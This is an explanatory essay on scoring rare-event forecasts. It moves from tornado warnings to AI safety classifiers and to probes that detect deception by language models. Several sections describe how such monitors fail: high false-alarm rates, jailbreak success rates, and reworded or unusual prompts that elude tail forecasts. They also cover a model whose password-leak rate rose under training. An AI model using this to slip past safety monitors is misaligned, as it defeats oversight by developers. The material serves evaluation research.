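| $5 | $14,015 | $51,000 | $23,500 |
| $100 | $280,300 | $51,000 | $33,000 |
| $500 | $1,401,500 | $51,000 | $73,000 |

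Finley's forecasts help the railway only in the middle row. If the precaution costs $5, the railway should take it every time, because the chance of a tornado was 0.9% even after a forecast of "no tornado". If it costs $500, the railway should never take it, because only 28% of Finley's warnings came true. His forecasts are worth following when the precaution costs between about $8.50 and $280.

Finley's forecasts are most valuable, relative to perfect forecasts, when the precaution costs about $18, or 1.8% of the loss. That percentage is both the base rate and the warning threshold implied by Peirce's score. At that cost, the forecasts save the railway 52% of what perfect forecasts would have saved, equal to their Peirce score of 0.52. The score therefore measures the forecasts' value to users whose precaution costs 1.8% of their loss. Other users may get much less value from them, or none.

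### Thirty years of US tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service has to choose one threshold for everyone who hears its warnings. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, examined the service's tornado warnings from 1986 to 2016. They separated tornadoes that forecasters had warned of in advance from those they warned of only once the tornado was on the ground.

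| Year | Warned in advance | Warned while in progress | Never warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| 1995 | 53% | 7% | 40% |
| 2003 | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| 2011 | 70% | 9% | 21% |
| 2012 | 63% | 12% | 26% |
| 2014 | 47% | 12% | 41% |
| 2016 | 50% | 14% | 36% |

The hit rate, counting only advance warnings, rose from about a quarter to two-thirds in some 15 years. Brooks and Correia attribute the gain in the early 1990s mostly to a new radar network. In the late 1990s forecasters seem to have lowered their threshold, which caught many more tornadoes for a small increase in false alarms. (Brooks had first proposed this explanation in 2004, in an analysis that Glahn (2005) called "provocative".)

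Most tornado warnings were still false alarms. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President’s Budget* (2006) gives the false-alarm ratio as 76% in fiscal year 2003, 74% in 2004 and 77% in 2005. The agency missed its false-alarm target for 2005 and explained that detecting more tornadoes had brought more false alarms, which emergency managers and the media considered "tolerable" in return for better detection and longer notice.

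In 2012 the hit rate and the false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings both fell. *NWS Tornado Warnings* (Kennedy, Brooks and Correia, 2019) found both drops in a regional analysis. The average notice for tornadoes warned in advance also fell, from 18.8 minutes over 1986–2011 to 15.6 minutes over 2012–2016.

Brooks and Correia think forecasters had begun to demand more evidence before warning, in response to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one that devastated Joplin, Missouri. The default length of a warning also went from 45 minutes to 30, which reduced both the notice and the hit rate. The evidence for a deliberate change is circumstantial but fairly strong:

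- The mix of weak and strong tornadoes hardly changed, and explains less than a tenth of the fall in the hit rate.
- There were fewer large outbreaks after 2011. Forecasters usually have more false alarms outside outbreaks, so the false-alarm ratio should have risen.
- Warnings for severe thunderstorms, which had not faced the same pressure over false alarms, showed little or no change in 2012.

Brooks and Correia use a model from signal detection theory to distinguish a change of threshold from a loss of skill. It assumes that one number can sum up the evidence for a tornado, and that this number follows one bell curve for storms that produce tornadoes and another for storms that do not. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, measures how well forecasters can tell the storms apart. The threshold is the level of evidence at which they issue a warning. Nobody records every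 storm for which a forecaster considered a warning and decided against it, so the model assumes that a tenth of the storms considered produce tornadoes. This figure is arbitrary, though Brooks and Correia think 5% and 20% are both unlikely.

In 2008–2011 the hit rate averaged about 66% and the false-alarm ratio about 75%, which gives a distance of 1.18 in the model. In 2012–2016 the hit rate averaged about 53%. The second column below shows what the other figures would have been if the distance had stayed the same.

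| | 2008–2011 | Higher threshold, same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 66% | 53% |
| False-alarm ratio | 75% | 69% |
| False-alarm rate | 22% | 13% |
| Peirce skill score | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Critical success index | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Forecasters in the second column are as good at telling storms apart as those in the first, but their Peirce score is lower and their critical success index is higher, because the two scores are highest at different thresholds. Someone who looked at only one score could conclude that the service had got worse, or better, when it had only raised its threshold for issuing warnings. Brooks and Correia recommend tracking the distance itself and setting the threshold separately, based on the estimated cost of each kind of error. They knew of no work that had estimated those costs.

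The most recent official assessment, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), uses data up to the 2022 fiscal year. The service met its goal for the false-alarm ratio in 9 of the 12 years since 2011, but has not met its goals for the hit rate or advance notice since then. Bewley and colleagues could not determine the cause, though they cite Brooks and Correia's explanation.

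The goals may be part of the trouble. The service currently aims for a hit rate of at least 72% and a false-alarm ratio of at most 71%. In the model above, achieving both requires a distance of about 1.4, whereas Brooks and Correia put the actual distance in 2008–2011 between 1 and 1.35. Forecasters with that much skill can meet either goal by moving the threshold, but not both. (The comparison is approximate, because the official hit rate gives partial credit for a warning issued while the tornado is on the ground.)

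*Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle* (Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway, 2024) points out that the official targets are also the same for every tornado. But most of the fall in the hit rate after 2011 was among the two weakest of the six classes of tornado. For tornadoes in the top three classes, Bewley and colleagues found that the service has met its goal for notice since 2008. A higher threshold that mostly misses weak tornadoes leads to fewer deaths than the overall hit rate would lead one to expect. The pressure to warn less continues. NOAA's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists more precise warnings "to reduce overwarning" among the service's planned improvements.

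### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

The cost-loss rule treats the cost of a false alarm as fixed. If people learn to ignore warnings after false alarms, each false alarm also makes the next correct warning less useful, so the threshold should be higher.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, adjusting for other influences. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. They also found that false alarms and advance notice had effects of about the same size, so the National Weather Service could not expect to save lives simply by accepting more false alarms to give people more notice, or the reverse.

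Later surveys disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, but that how often people thought warnings were false did not predict their behavior. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found no relationship between a county's false-alarm ratio and whether residents took protective action. People's estimates of the ratio were not correlated with the actual ratio, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

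People are unlikely to be put off by a false-alarm ratio they do not know, but they might react to a few memorable false alarms nearby, or copy neighbours who have stopped responding to warnings. The casualty study has the advantage of measuring deaths and injuries instead of what people say they did, but it compares places, and places with many false alarms may be dangerous for reasons nobody measured. Deaths are also rare. NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, told Bewley and colleagues that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anybody, and half of those kill one person. The evidence seems good enough to treat lost trust as a possible harm of false alarms, but not to say how large that harm is. Bewley and colleagues found that the Weather Service has no data of its own on how the public responds to its warnings.

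### One harmful case in 10,000

An AI detector usually works with a much lower base rate than a tornado forecaster. Suppose it has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and that one case in 10,000 is harmful. A million cases then include 100 harmful ones, of which it catches 95. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is about 10,000 false alarms. The share of flags that are right is

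95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%,

or about one in 106. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, 99% of the same detector's flags would be right. Its Peirce score is 0.94 on both.

The odds that a flagged case is harmful equal the odds before the flag, multiplied by H / F. For this detector H / F is 95, so a flag makes the odds of harm 95 times higher both on the balanced test set and in use. They go from 1:1 to 95:1 on the test set, and from 1:9,999 to about 1:105 in use, where harmful cases are much rarer.

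A higher hit rate would not help much. Even if the detector caught everything, only 0.99% of its flags would be right. The false-alarm rate matters far more, as the next table shows for a hit rate of 95%.

| False-alarm rate | Flags that are right, 50% harmful | 1% harmful | 0.01% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 49% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99% | 49% |

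Evaluators need a very large number of harmless cases to show that a detector belongs in the bottom row. Even a detector from the top row would have had a 44% chance of raising no false alarms on the 80 or so benign prompts in Anthropic's nuclear test.

Computer security researchers met this problem much earlier. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. A detector that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000 would raise ten false alarms a day, so a third of its alarms would be wrong. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, only one alarm in 500 would be right. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

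The detector with rates of 95% and 1% is close to a real one. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe to detect deception by a language model from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. They tested it on a Llama model in situations such as hiding insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones.

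Fixing the false-alarm rate in advance is good practice, because it stops a probe from looking better just by flagging more. But 1% is a convenient figure for research and is not based on any estimate of the consequences of errors. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, over 99% of this probe's flags would be wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered its performance insufficient for a robust defence.

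### Choosing the threshold

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, as tornado forecasters did in 2012. The table applies the same bell-curve model to the detector with rates of 95% and 1%, again with 100 harmful cases in a million. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Flags that are right | Added false alarms per added catch |
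|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 38 | 10 | 79% | |
| 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 37% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 43 |
| 1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | about 650 |

The last column is the one to compare with the harm done by false alarms and misses. Moving from the third row to the fourth is worthwhile only if catching one more harmful case justifies about 650 more false alarms. That could be reasonable if a false alarm slightly delays a reply and a miss gives someone help with a biological weapon, but clearly not if each flag closes a customer's account and the typical harm is a rude joke.

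Real detectors may not follow bell curves so far from the average. Their false alarms often come from harmless cases that resemble harmful ones, such as the news about the Middle East that Anthropic's nuclear classifier wrongly flagged. Raising the threshold may remove few of these false alarms. Developers should therefore measure the rates at each threshold they are considering rather than extrapolate from the rates at 1%.

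### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

Researchers often report a detector's performance without choosing a threshold. They plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and report the area under it. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is the same measure as discrimination in the confidence experiments.

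The area under the ROC curve helps separate a forecaster's skill from their caution, because changing the warning threshold only moves the forecaster along the curve. In Brooks and Correia's model, the area for US tornado warnings is about 0.80 both before and after the threshold changed in 2012. The area also does not depend on the base rate.

The weakness of the area under the ROC curve is that it gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. If one case in 10,000 is harmful, a developer may be able to tolerate a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. The range from 0% to 0.1% is a thousandth of the graph's width, so it contributes at most 0.001 to the area. The rest of the area comes from thresholds that would raise too many false alarms for the developer to use.

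Two hypothetical detectors show how misleading this can be. Detector A gives 90% of harmful cases a higher score than any harmless case, but cannot distinguish the other 10% from harmless cases. Detector B ranks every harmful case above 96% of the harmless ones, but mixes them randomly with the remaining 4%.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 5% | 90.5% | 100% |
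| Hit rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | 90% | 2.5% |

B has the larger area under the curve but is nearly useless for rare harm, because some harmless cases always score as high as the harmful ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported areas between 0.96 and 0.999 for their probe, but the hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate is considerably more informative. The hit rate at 0.1% or 0.01% would be more informative still, if the test included enough harmless cases to measure it.

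### Refusals on real traffic

A company with users can measure false alarms on their conversations. Anthropic did this for its constitutional classifiers, which check users' requests and the model's answers. It trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. An earlier prototype also resisted attacks but refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

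The improved version raised the share of real conversations that ended in a refusal by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that refuses 0.05% of real traffic.

These figures are more informative than a false-alarm rate from a test set, since they come from the mix of cases the classifier faces in use. They also require little labelling, because if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate cannot be much higher than the overall refusal rate. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million conversations produce 500 refusals. If 100 of the million were harmful and the classifier caught them all, 20% of its refusals would be correct. At the earlier figure of 0.38%, there would be 3,800 refusals, and under 3% of them would be correct.

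However, the true base rate is unknown, and refusals on ordinary traffic provide no information about misses. Anthropic estimates the hit rate from artificial attacks and from attempts by people it invites to break the system. The two halves of the table therefore come from different populations, and the hit rate could be much lower against an attacker who tries something the testers did not.

### Reviewing flags in stages

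Low precision may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a closer look. Under the cost-loss rule, a response that takes little effort is justified even at a low probability. US tornado alerts work similarly. The Storm Prediction Center issues a "watch" for counties where tornadoes are possible, and the local office issues a "warning" for a smaller area under threat. People can prepare during a watch without taking shelter.

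*Constitutional Classifiers++* applies the same idea. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. Together they use about a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier that reads every exchange.

The second stage's flags are more often correct because the base rate of harm is higher among the cases it checks. The first detector above turns a million cases into 10,094 flags, of which 95 are harmful. Suppose a second detector has the same rates of 95% and 1%, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It keeps 90 of the harmful cases and about 100 of the harmless ones, so 47% of the remaining flags are correct. However, the system now misses ten harmful cases in 100 instead of five.

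The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the two detectors make errors independently. If half of the first detector's false alarms are close lookalikes that also trigger the second, about 5,050 false alarms remain and fewer than 2% of the final flags are correct. A second stage helps most when it uses information the first lacked, as when Anthropic's reviewers of nuclear conversations looked at several flagged conversations together.

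Human reviewers can supply some of that information, but they are slow and make errors. At three minutes a flag, 10,094 flags take about 500 hours. If the system withholds each flagged reply until someone has checked it, thousands of harmless users wait, and if it sends the reply first, review can only limit further harm. Staged review therefore suits misuse investigations and account closures, where a day's delay matters little. A classifier that must stop a dangerous answer as the model writes it has to achieve a low false-alarm rate within seconds.

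## Scores for events that almost never happen

If harm becomes rarer while a detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, a larger share of its flags are wrong, but it still catches the same share of the harm. When weather forecasters turn from ordinary rain to downpours, they usually also miss a larger share of the events, and most of their scores move towards 0, 1 or infinity.

### Heavy rain at Eskdalemuir

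Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, demonstrated this with 6,266 six-hour rainfall totals from Eskdalemuir, an observatory in Scotland, and the Met Office's forecasts of them. They counted a total as an event if it exceeded a threshold, and kept raising the threshold. About one total in ten exceeded 5 mm. At every threshold they adjusted the forecasts so there were as many warnings as events. For comparison, they scored random forecasts and "persistence" forecasts, which assume that the next six hours will be like the last six.

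At high thresholds, accuracy was close to 100% for all three kinds of forecast, even the random ones. Peirce's score and the equitable threat score were close to 0 for all three. The odds ratio, which is hits × correct negatives divided by misses × false alarms, kept rising with the threshold for the Met Office's forecasts. Depending on which score they used, someone could conclude that the Met Office was nearly perfect at forecasting extreme rain, nearly useless at it, or better at it than at forecasting drizzle.

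The explanation lies in how fast the hits disappear. If random warnings are as frequent as the event, their hit rate equals the base rate p, so it falls tenfold when the event becomes ten times rarer. Skilled forecasters lose hits more slowly. Stephenson and colleagues assume that for rare events

H ≈ κ × p^δ,

where κ is a constant and δ measures the speed of the loss. For random forecasts δ is 1. It would be 0 for forecasters who caught the same share of events however rare they became, but nobody had documented this in meteorology. At Eskdalemuir, δ was 0.21 for the Met Office and 0.48 for persistence. Each time the event became ten times rarer, the Met Office therefore kept about 62% of its hit rate and persistence about 33%.

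The table follows a hypothetical forecaster with the Met Office's δ, a κ of 1 and as many warnings as events.

| Base rate | Hit rate | Accuracy | Peirce skill score | Critical success index | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 92.3% | 0.57 | 0.45 | 36 |
| 1% | 38% | 98.8% | 0.37 | 0.23 | 97 |
| 0.1% | 23% | 99.85% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 399 |
| 0.01% | 14% | 99.98% | 0.14 | 0.08 | 1,975 |

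The forecaster gets about six times as many hits as random warnings would in the top row and about 1,400 times as many in the bottom row, yet Peirce's score falls by three-quarters.

### Repairing the scores, 2008 to 2011

Stephenson and colleagues proposed scoring the speed of the loss itself. Their extreme dependency score (EDS), for n forecasts, is

EDS = 2 × ln p / ln(hits / n) − 1.

If the power law holds, this score approaches (1 − δ) / (1 + δ) as the event gets rarer, so it settles at a different value for each forecaster instead of falling to 0 for everyone. At Eskdalemuir it settled quickly, at about 0.65 for the Met Office, 0.35 for persistence and 0 for random forecasts.

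Finley's tornado forecasts have an extreme dependency score (EDS) of 0.74. But the formula leaves out false alarms, so a forecaster who always warned of a tornado would score a perfect 1. Stephenson and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the number of warnings in advance.

That adjustment is hard to make for cloud cover, because the sky is so often completely clear or completely overcast. Hogan, O’Connor and Illingworth (2009), in *Verification of cloud-fraction forecasts*, therefore put the number of warnings into the formula. Their symmetric extreme dependency score (SEDS) is

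SEDS = (ln(warnings / n) + ln p) / ln(hits / n) − 1.

Finley's forecasts score 0.59, and always warning scores 0. The score was also described as independent of how often the event occurs. In 2011 Ferro and Stephenson showed in *Extremal Dependence Indices* that it does depend on how often the event occurs, and that meteorologists had been confusing two problems.

Raising the rain threshold at Eskdalemuir changes the event being forecast. The location of a downpour is harder to forecast than that of a shower, so even the hit rate falls, although it does not depend on the base rate. A score depends on the base rate if it changes when the sample contains more events, as it might in a wet year, while the event and the forecaster stay the same. Only scores that can be calculated from H and F alone are free of this dependence.

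Ferro and Stephenson illustrate this with three invented sets of 1,000 forecasts. The middle column has the same forecaster as the first but three times as many events. In the last column, the forecaster has changed and issues 300 warnings, as many as there are events.

| | 100 events | 300 events, same forecaster | 300 events, changed forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 55% | 55% | 65% |
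| False-alarm rate | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| EDS | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| SEDS | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| EDI | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| SEDI | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The EDS falls from 0.59 to 0.34 although the forecaster is no worse. The symmetric version falls too, but only slightly.

The bottom two rows are Ferro and Stephenson's replacements. They noticed that F is close to p when the event is rare and warnings are as frequent as events, so they put F in place of p. This gives the extremal dependence index,

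EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H).

The symmetric extremal dependence index adds terms that keep the score the same if "event" and "non-event" swap labels:

SEDI = (ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)) / (ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)).

Finley's H is 0.549 and his F is 0.0262, so

EDI = (−3.643 + 0.600) / (−3.643 − 0.600) = 0.72

SEDI = −3.814 / −5.066 = 0.75.

All forecasters with the same EDI lie on one curve, H = F^x, where x is (1 − EDI) / (1 + EDI). For Finley, x is 0.165. If warning only in clearer cases had moved him along this curve, he could have cut his false-alarm rate tenfold and kept 68% of his hit rate.

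### What the new indices still need

Ferro and Stephenson recommend using these indices only after recalibrating the forecasts so that the number of warnings matches the number of events. Finley issued 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes, so recalibration would mean withdrawing the 49 he was least sure of. His records don't show which those were, because he wrote only "favourable" or "unfavourable". His scores of 0.72 and 0.75 therefore describe the table he produced and are a poor guide to how he would have done if tornadoes had been rarer.

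Without recalibration, the indices also don't settle how often a forecaster should warn. The hypothetical rival who predicted 46 of Finley's 51 tornadoes but raised 600 false alarms gets an EDI of 0.87 and a SEDI of 0.83, both higher than Finley's.

No formula removes the problem of small samples. If the hit rate follows the power law above, the standard error from Stephenson and colleagues gives a 95% range of about ±0.09 for the EDS at Eskdalemuir for rain with a base rate of 1% (63 events). At a base rate of 0.2% (about 13 events), the range is ±0.20, which makes it hard to tell the Met Office's forecasts from persistence forecasts. Empty cells also cause problems. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had no false alarms in its test, which leaves SEDI undefined and pushes EDI to 1 whatever the hit rate.

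Forecasters still use the indices. At a European conference in September, Odak, Perić and Lozuk (2026) presented *The Extremal Dependence Index (EDI)*, a study of wind forecasts from two similar models at the Croatian weather service. They had not expected EDI to work for common winds, but found that it assessed rare and frequent events consistently. This makes sense, since the formula doesn't require the event to be rare.

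### When a test finds no failures

All of these scores require at least a few hits. An AI safety test may produce no failures, and the evaluators then have to say how common failures could still be.

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

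(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If people use the model ten million times a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one expected failure a day, evaluators would need 30 million trials without a failure, the equivalent of three days of use.

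Anthropic's nuclear classifier produced no false alarms on roughly 80 benign prompts, which by the same rule is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.7%.

The bound depends on the trials being independent. If evaluators run 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the scenario almost entirely determines whether the model fails, the 1,000 runs are effectively 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6%. The trials must also resemble real use, which test scenarios often don't.

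The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a test with no failures cannot distinguish a failure probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. To learn more without running millions of trials, researchers have tried making failures more common and correcting for it afterwards. They have also tried measuring how close the model comes to failing.

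### Making rare outputs more common

Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a small language model chooses a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when given random inputs of a certain kind, such as fragments of Python code. To find the true frequencies, they ran each of three models on about 4.3 billion inputs of each of eight kinds. They then picked tokens that the model chose between once in 100,000 times and once in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have missed the token.

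Their most successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the rare output is more common. It then weights each input that produces the output to correct for the alteration. If the alteration makes an input 1,000 times as likely, that input counts as one thousandth of an occurrence.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal states and extends it to the region where the model would produce the rare output. The better version splits each state into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be. A simpler version that assumed a bell curve did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

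Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling requires finding an input that triggers the failure. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is practically impossible to find an input that produces a given code, even though it is easy to work out how often each code should occur.

Many of the estimates were exactly zero, and this caused a scoring problem. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the penalty

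p / q − ln(p / q) − 1,

which is infinite when q is zero, just as the logarithmic score is for a forecaster who calls a tornado impossible. They dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in real use. They designed a proper score that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also tried multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, a one-in-100-million event might become eight steps with a one-in-ten chance each.

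Which method did best depended on the penalty. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's own penalty is also higher for underestimates, at 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

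### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Wu and Hilton's estimators work on single tokens and artificial inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to forecast harmful answers to realistic requests. A language model's output is partly random, so even a request it nearly always refuses has a small probability of getting a harmful answer. They measure this probability for every query in a test and extrapolate from the highest values using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

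1. Take a test set of m queries and find each query's probability q of producing the bad output.
2. Convert each q to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q). This spreads out the tiny probabilities and rises whenever q rises.
3. Rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of the share of queries reaching each score on the other axis. Extreme value theory predicts a nearly straight line for a broad class of distributions.
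5. Extend the line to one query in n, where n is the size of the deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance of producing the bad output, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 chance. On the straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. This would warn a developer about harmful answers even if the test had produced none.

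Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models with queries asking for instructions on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among up to 90,000, and the chance of at least one bad output among up to 500,000. They compared the line with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

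| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is usually informative, but some forecasts are useless, and nothing in a forecast shows whether it is one of them. The method tended to err on the safe side, with only 34% of its worst-query forecasts too low, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

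Most of the probabilities in these experiments were for one exact sentence. Such a probability is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a query, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They adjust the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and reweight them as in importance sampling. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable grader.

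They also showed that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request about making somebody feel inferior because of their gender also raised the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully, from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 for the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

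Angell and colleagues then used part of their collection of rewordings to forecast the worst query in the rest, with good results. But this was an easy test, because they split the collection at random, so rewordings of the same request would usually have been in both parts.

### What the tail has to look like

Meteorologists and AI researchers both assume that extreme cases continue a pattern visible in milder ones. The extreme dependency scores depend on the hit rate following a single power law as events become rarer, and on the ratio of warnings to events settling at a constant. Jones and colleagues depend on their points staying on a straight line.

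The choice of curve can matter more than the data. The AI detector, for example, has a hit rate of 95% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% would reduce the hit rate to 38% on the bell-curve model, but only to 88% on the curve that EDI implies. Both curves pass through the same measured point, so a test at a 1% false-alarm rate cannot show which is right.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out when the forecasts of Jones and colleagues are too high or too low. The forecast is too high if the points curve so that high scores are rarer than the line implies, and too low if they curve the other way. Even when the tail is perfectly straight, the usual way of placing the top ten points makes the forecast slightly too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues seldom underestimated.

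Missing a whole kind of input is more dangerous. If one prompt in 100 million gets around a model's safety training, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. This seems to happen with real users too. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

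Importance sampling has a similar weakness. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates become erratic or collapse if the altered model seldom fails in some of the ways the original does. The sampler may miss those failures, or find one and give it an enormous weight.

Extreme weather can also behave differently from ordinary weather. Stephenson and colleagues note that heavy rain often comes from storms that forecasters can in principle predict, whereas light rain falls almost at random. A pattern fitted to light rain might therefore understate forecasters' skill with heavy rain. For AI, a pattern fitted to ordinary prompts is more likely to understate the risk, because people who want harmful answers look for the unusual prompts that produce them. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt in this way, and they extrapolated over only about three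 orders of magnitude.

To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model until its worst failures fall on the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about 3. They had to add a safeguard to stop the training from improving the forecast at the expense of safety. In a run without it, the forecasts became much more accurate, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

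## Which cases are counted, and who decides that the event happened

Every score described so far is calculated from the four counts in the table. To produce those counts, somebody has to decide where a forecast applied, whether a tornado occurred and which quiet periods to include.

### Unseen tornadoes and near misses

Finley's 51 tornadoes were only the ones somebody reported. If a tornado passed unseen between his 800 stations, a hit was recorded as a false alarm, which made Finley look worse than he was, or a miss was recorded as a correct negative, which made him look better.

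According to Murphy, Hazen listed this in 1887 among six objections to Gilbert's scoring. Observers also had trouble telling tornadoes from other destructive storms, and a district with several tornadoes counted the same as a district with one. Distance made no difference either, so a tornado just outside a warned district meant a false alarm in that district and, if the neighbouring district had no warning, a miss there. Hazen proposed giving partial credit according to how far a tornado was from the centre of the district, and calculated a success rate of 49% for the forecasts of June 1885.

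Another critic, Curtis, scored the forecasts for the same month with Gilbert's ratios. The critical success index was 0.21, or 0.14 with the chance hits removed. When Curtis included adjacent districts in both the forecasts and the observations, the index rose to 0.40. Curtis concluded that fixed districts were unsuitable and suggested that the forecaster instead lay a card covering about 400 by 600 miles on each day's weather map. The score would compare the number of tornadoes inside and outside the card's area.

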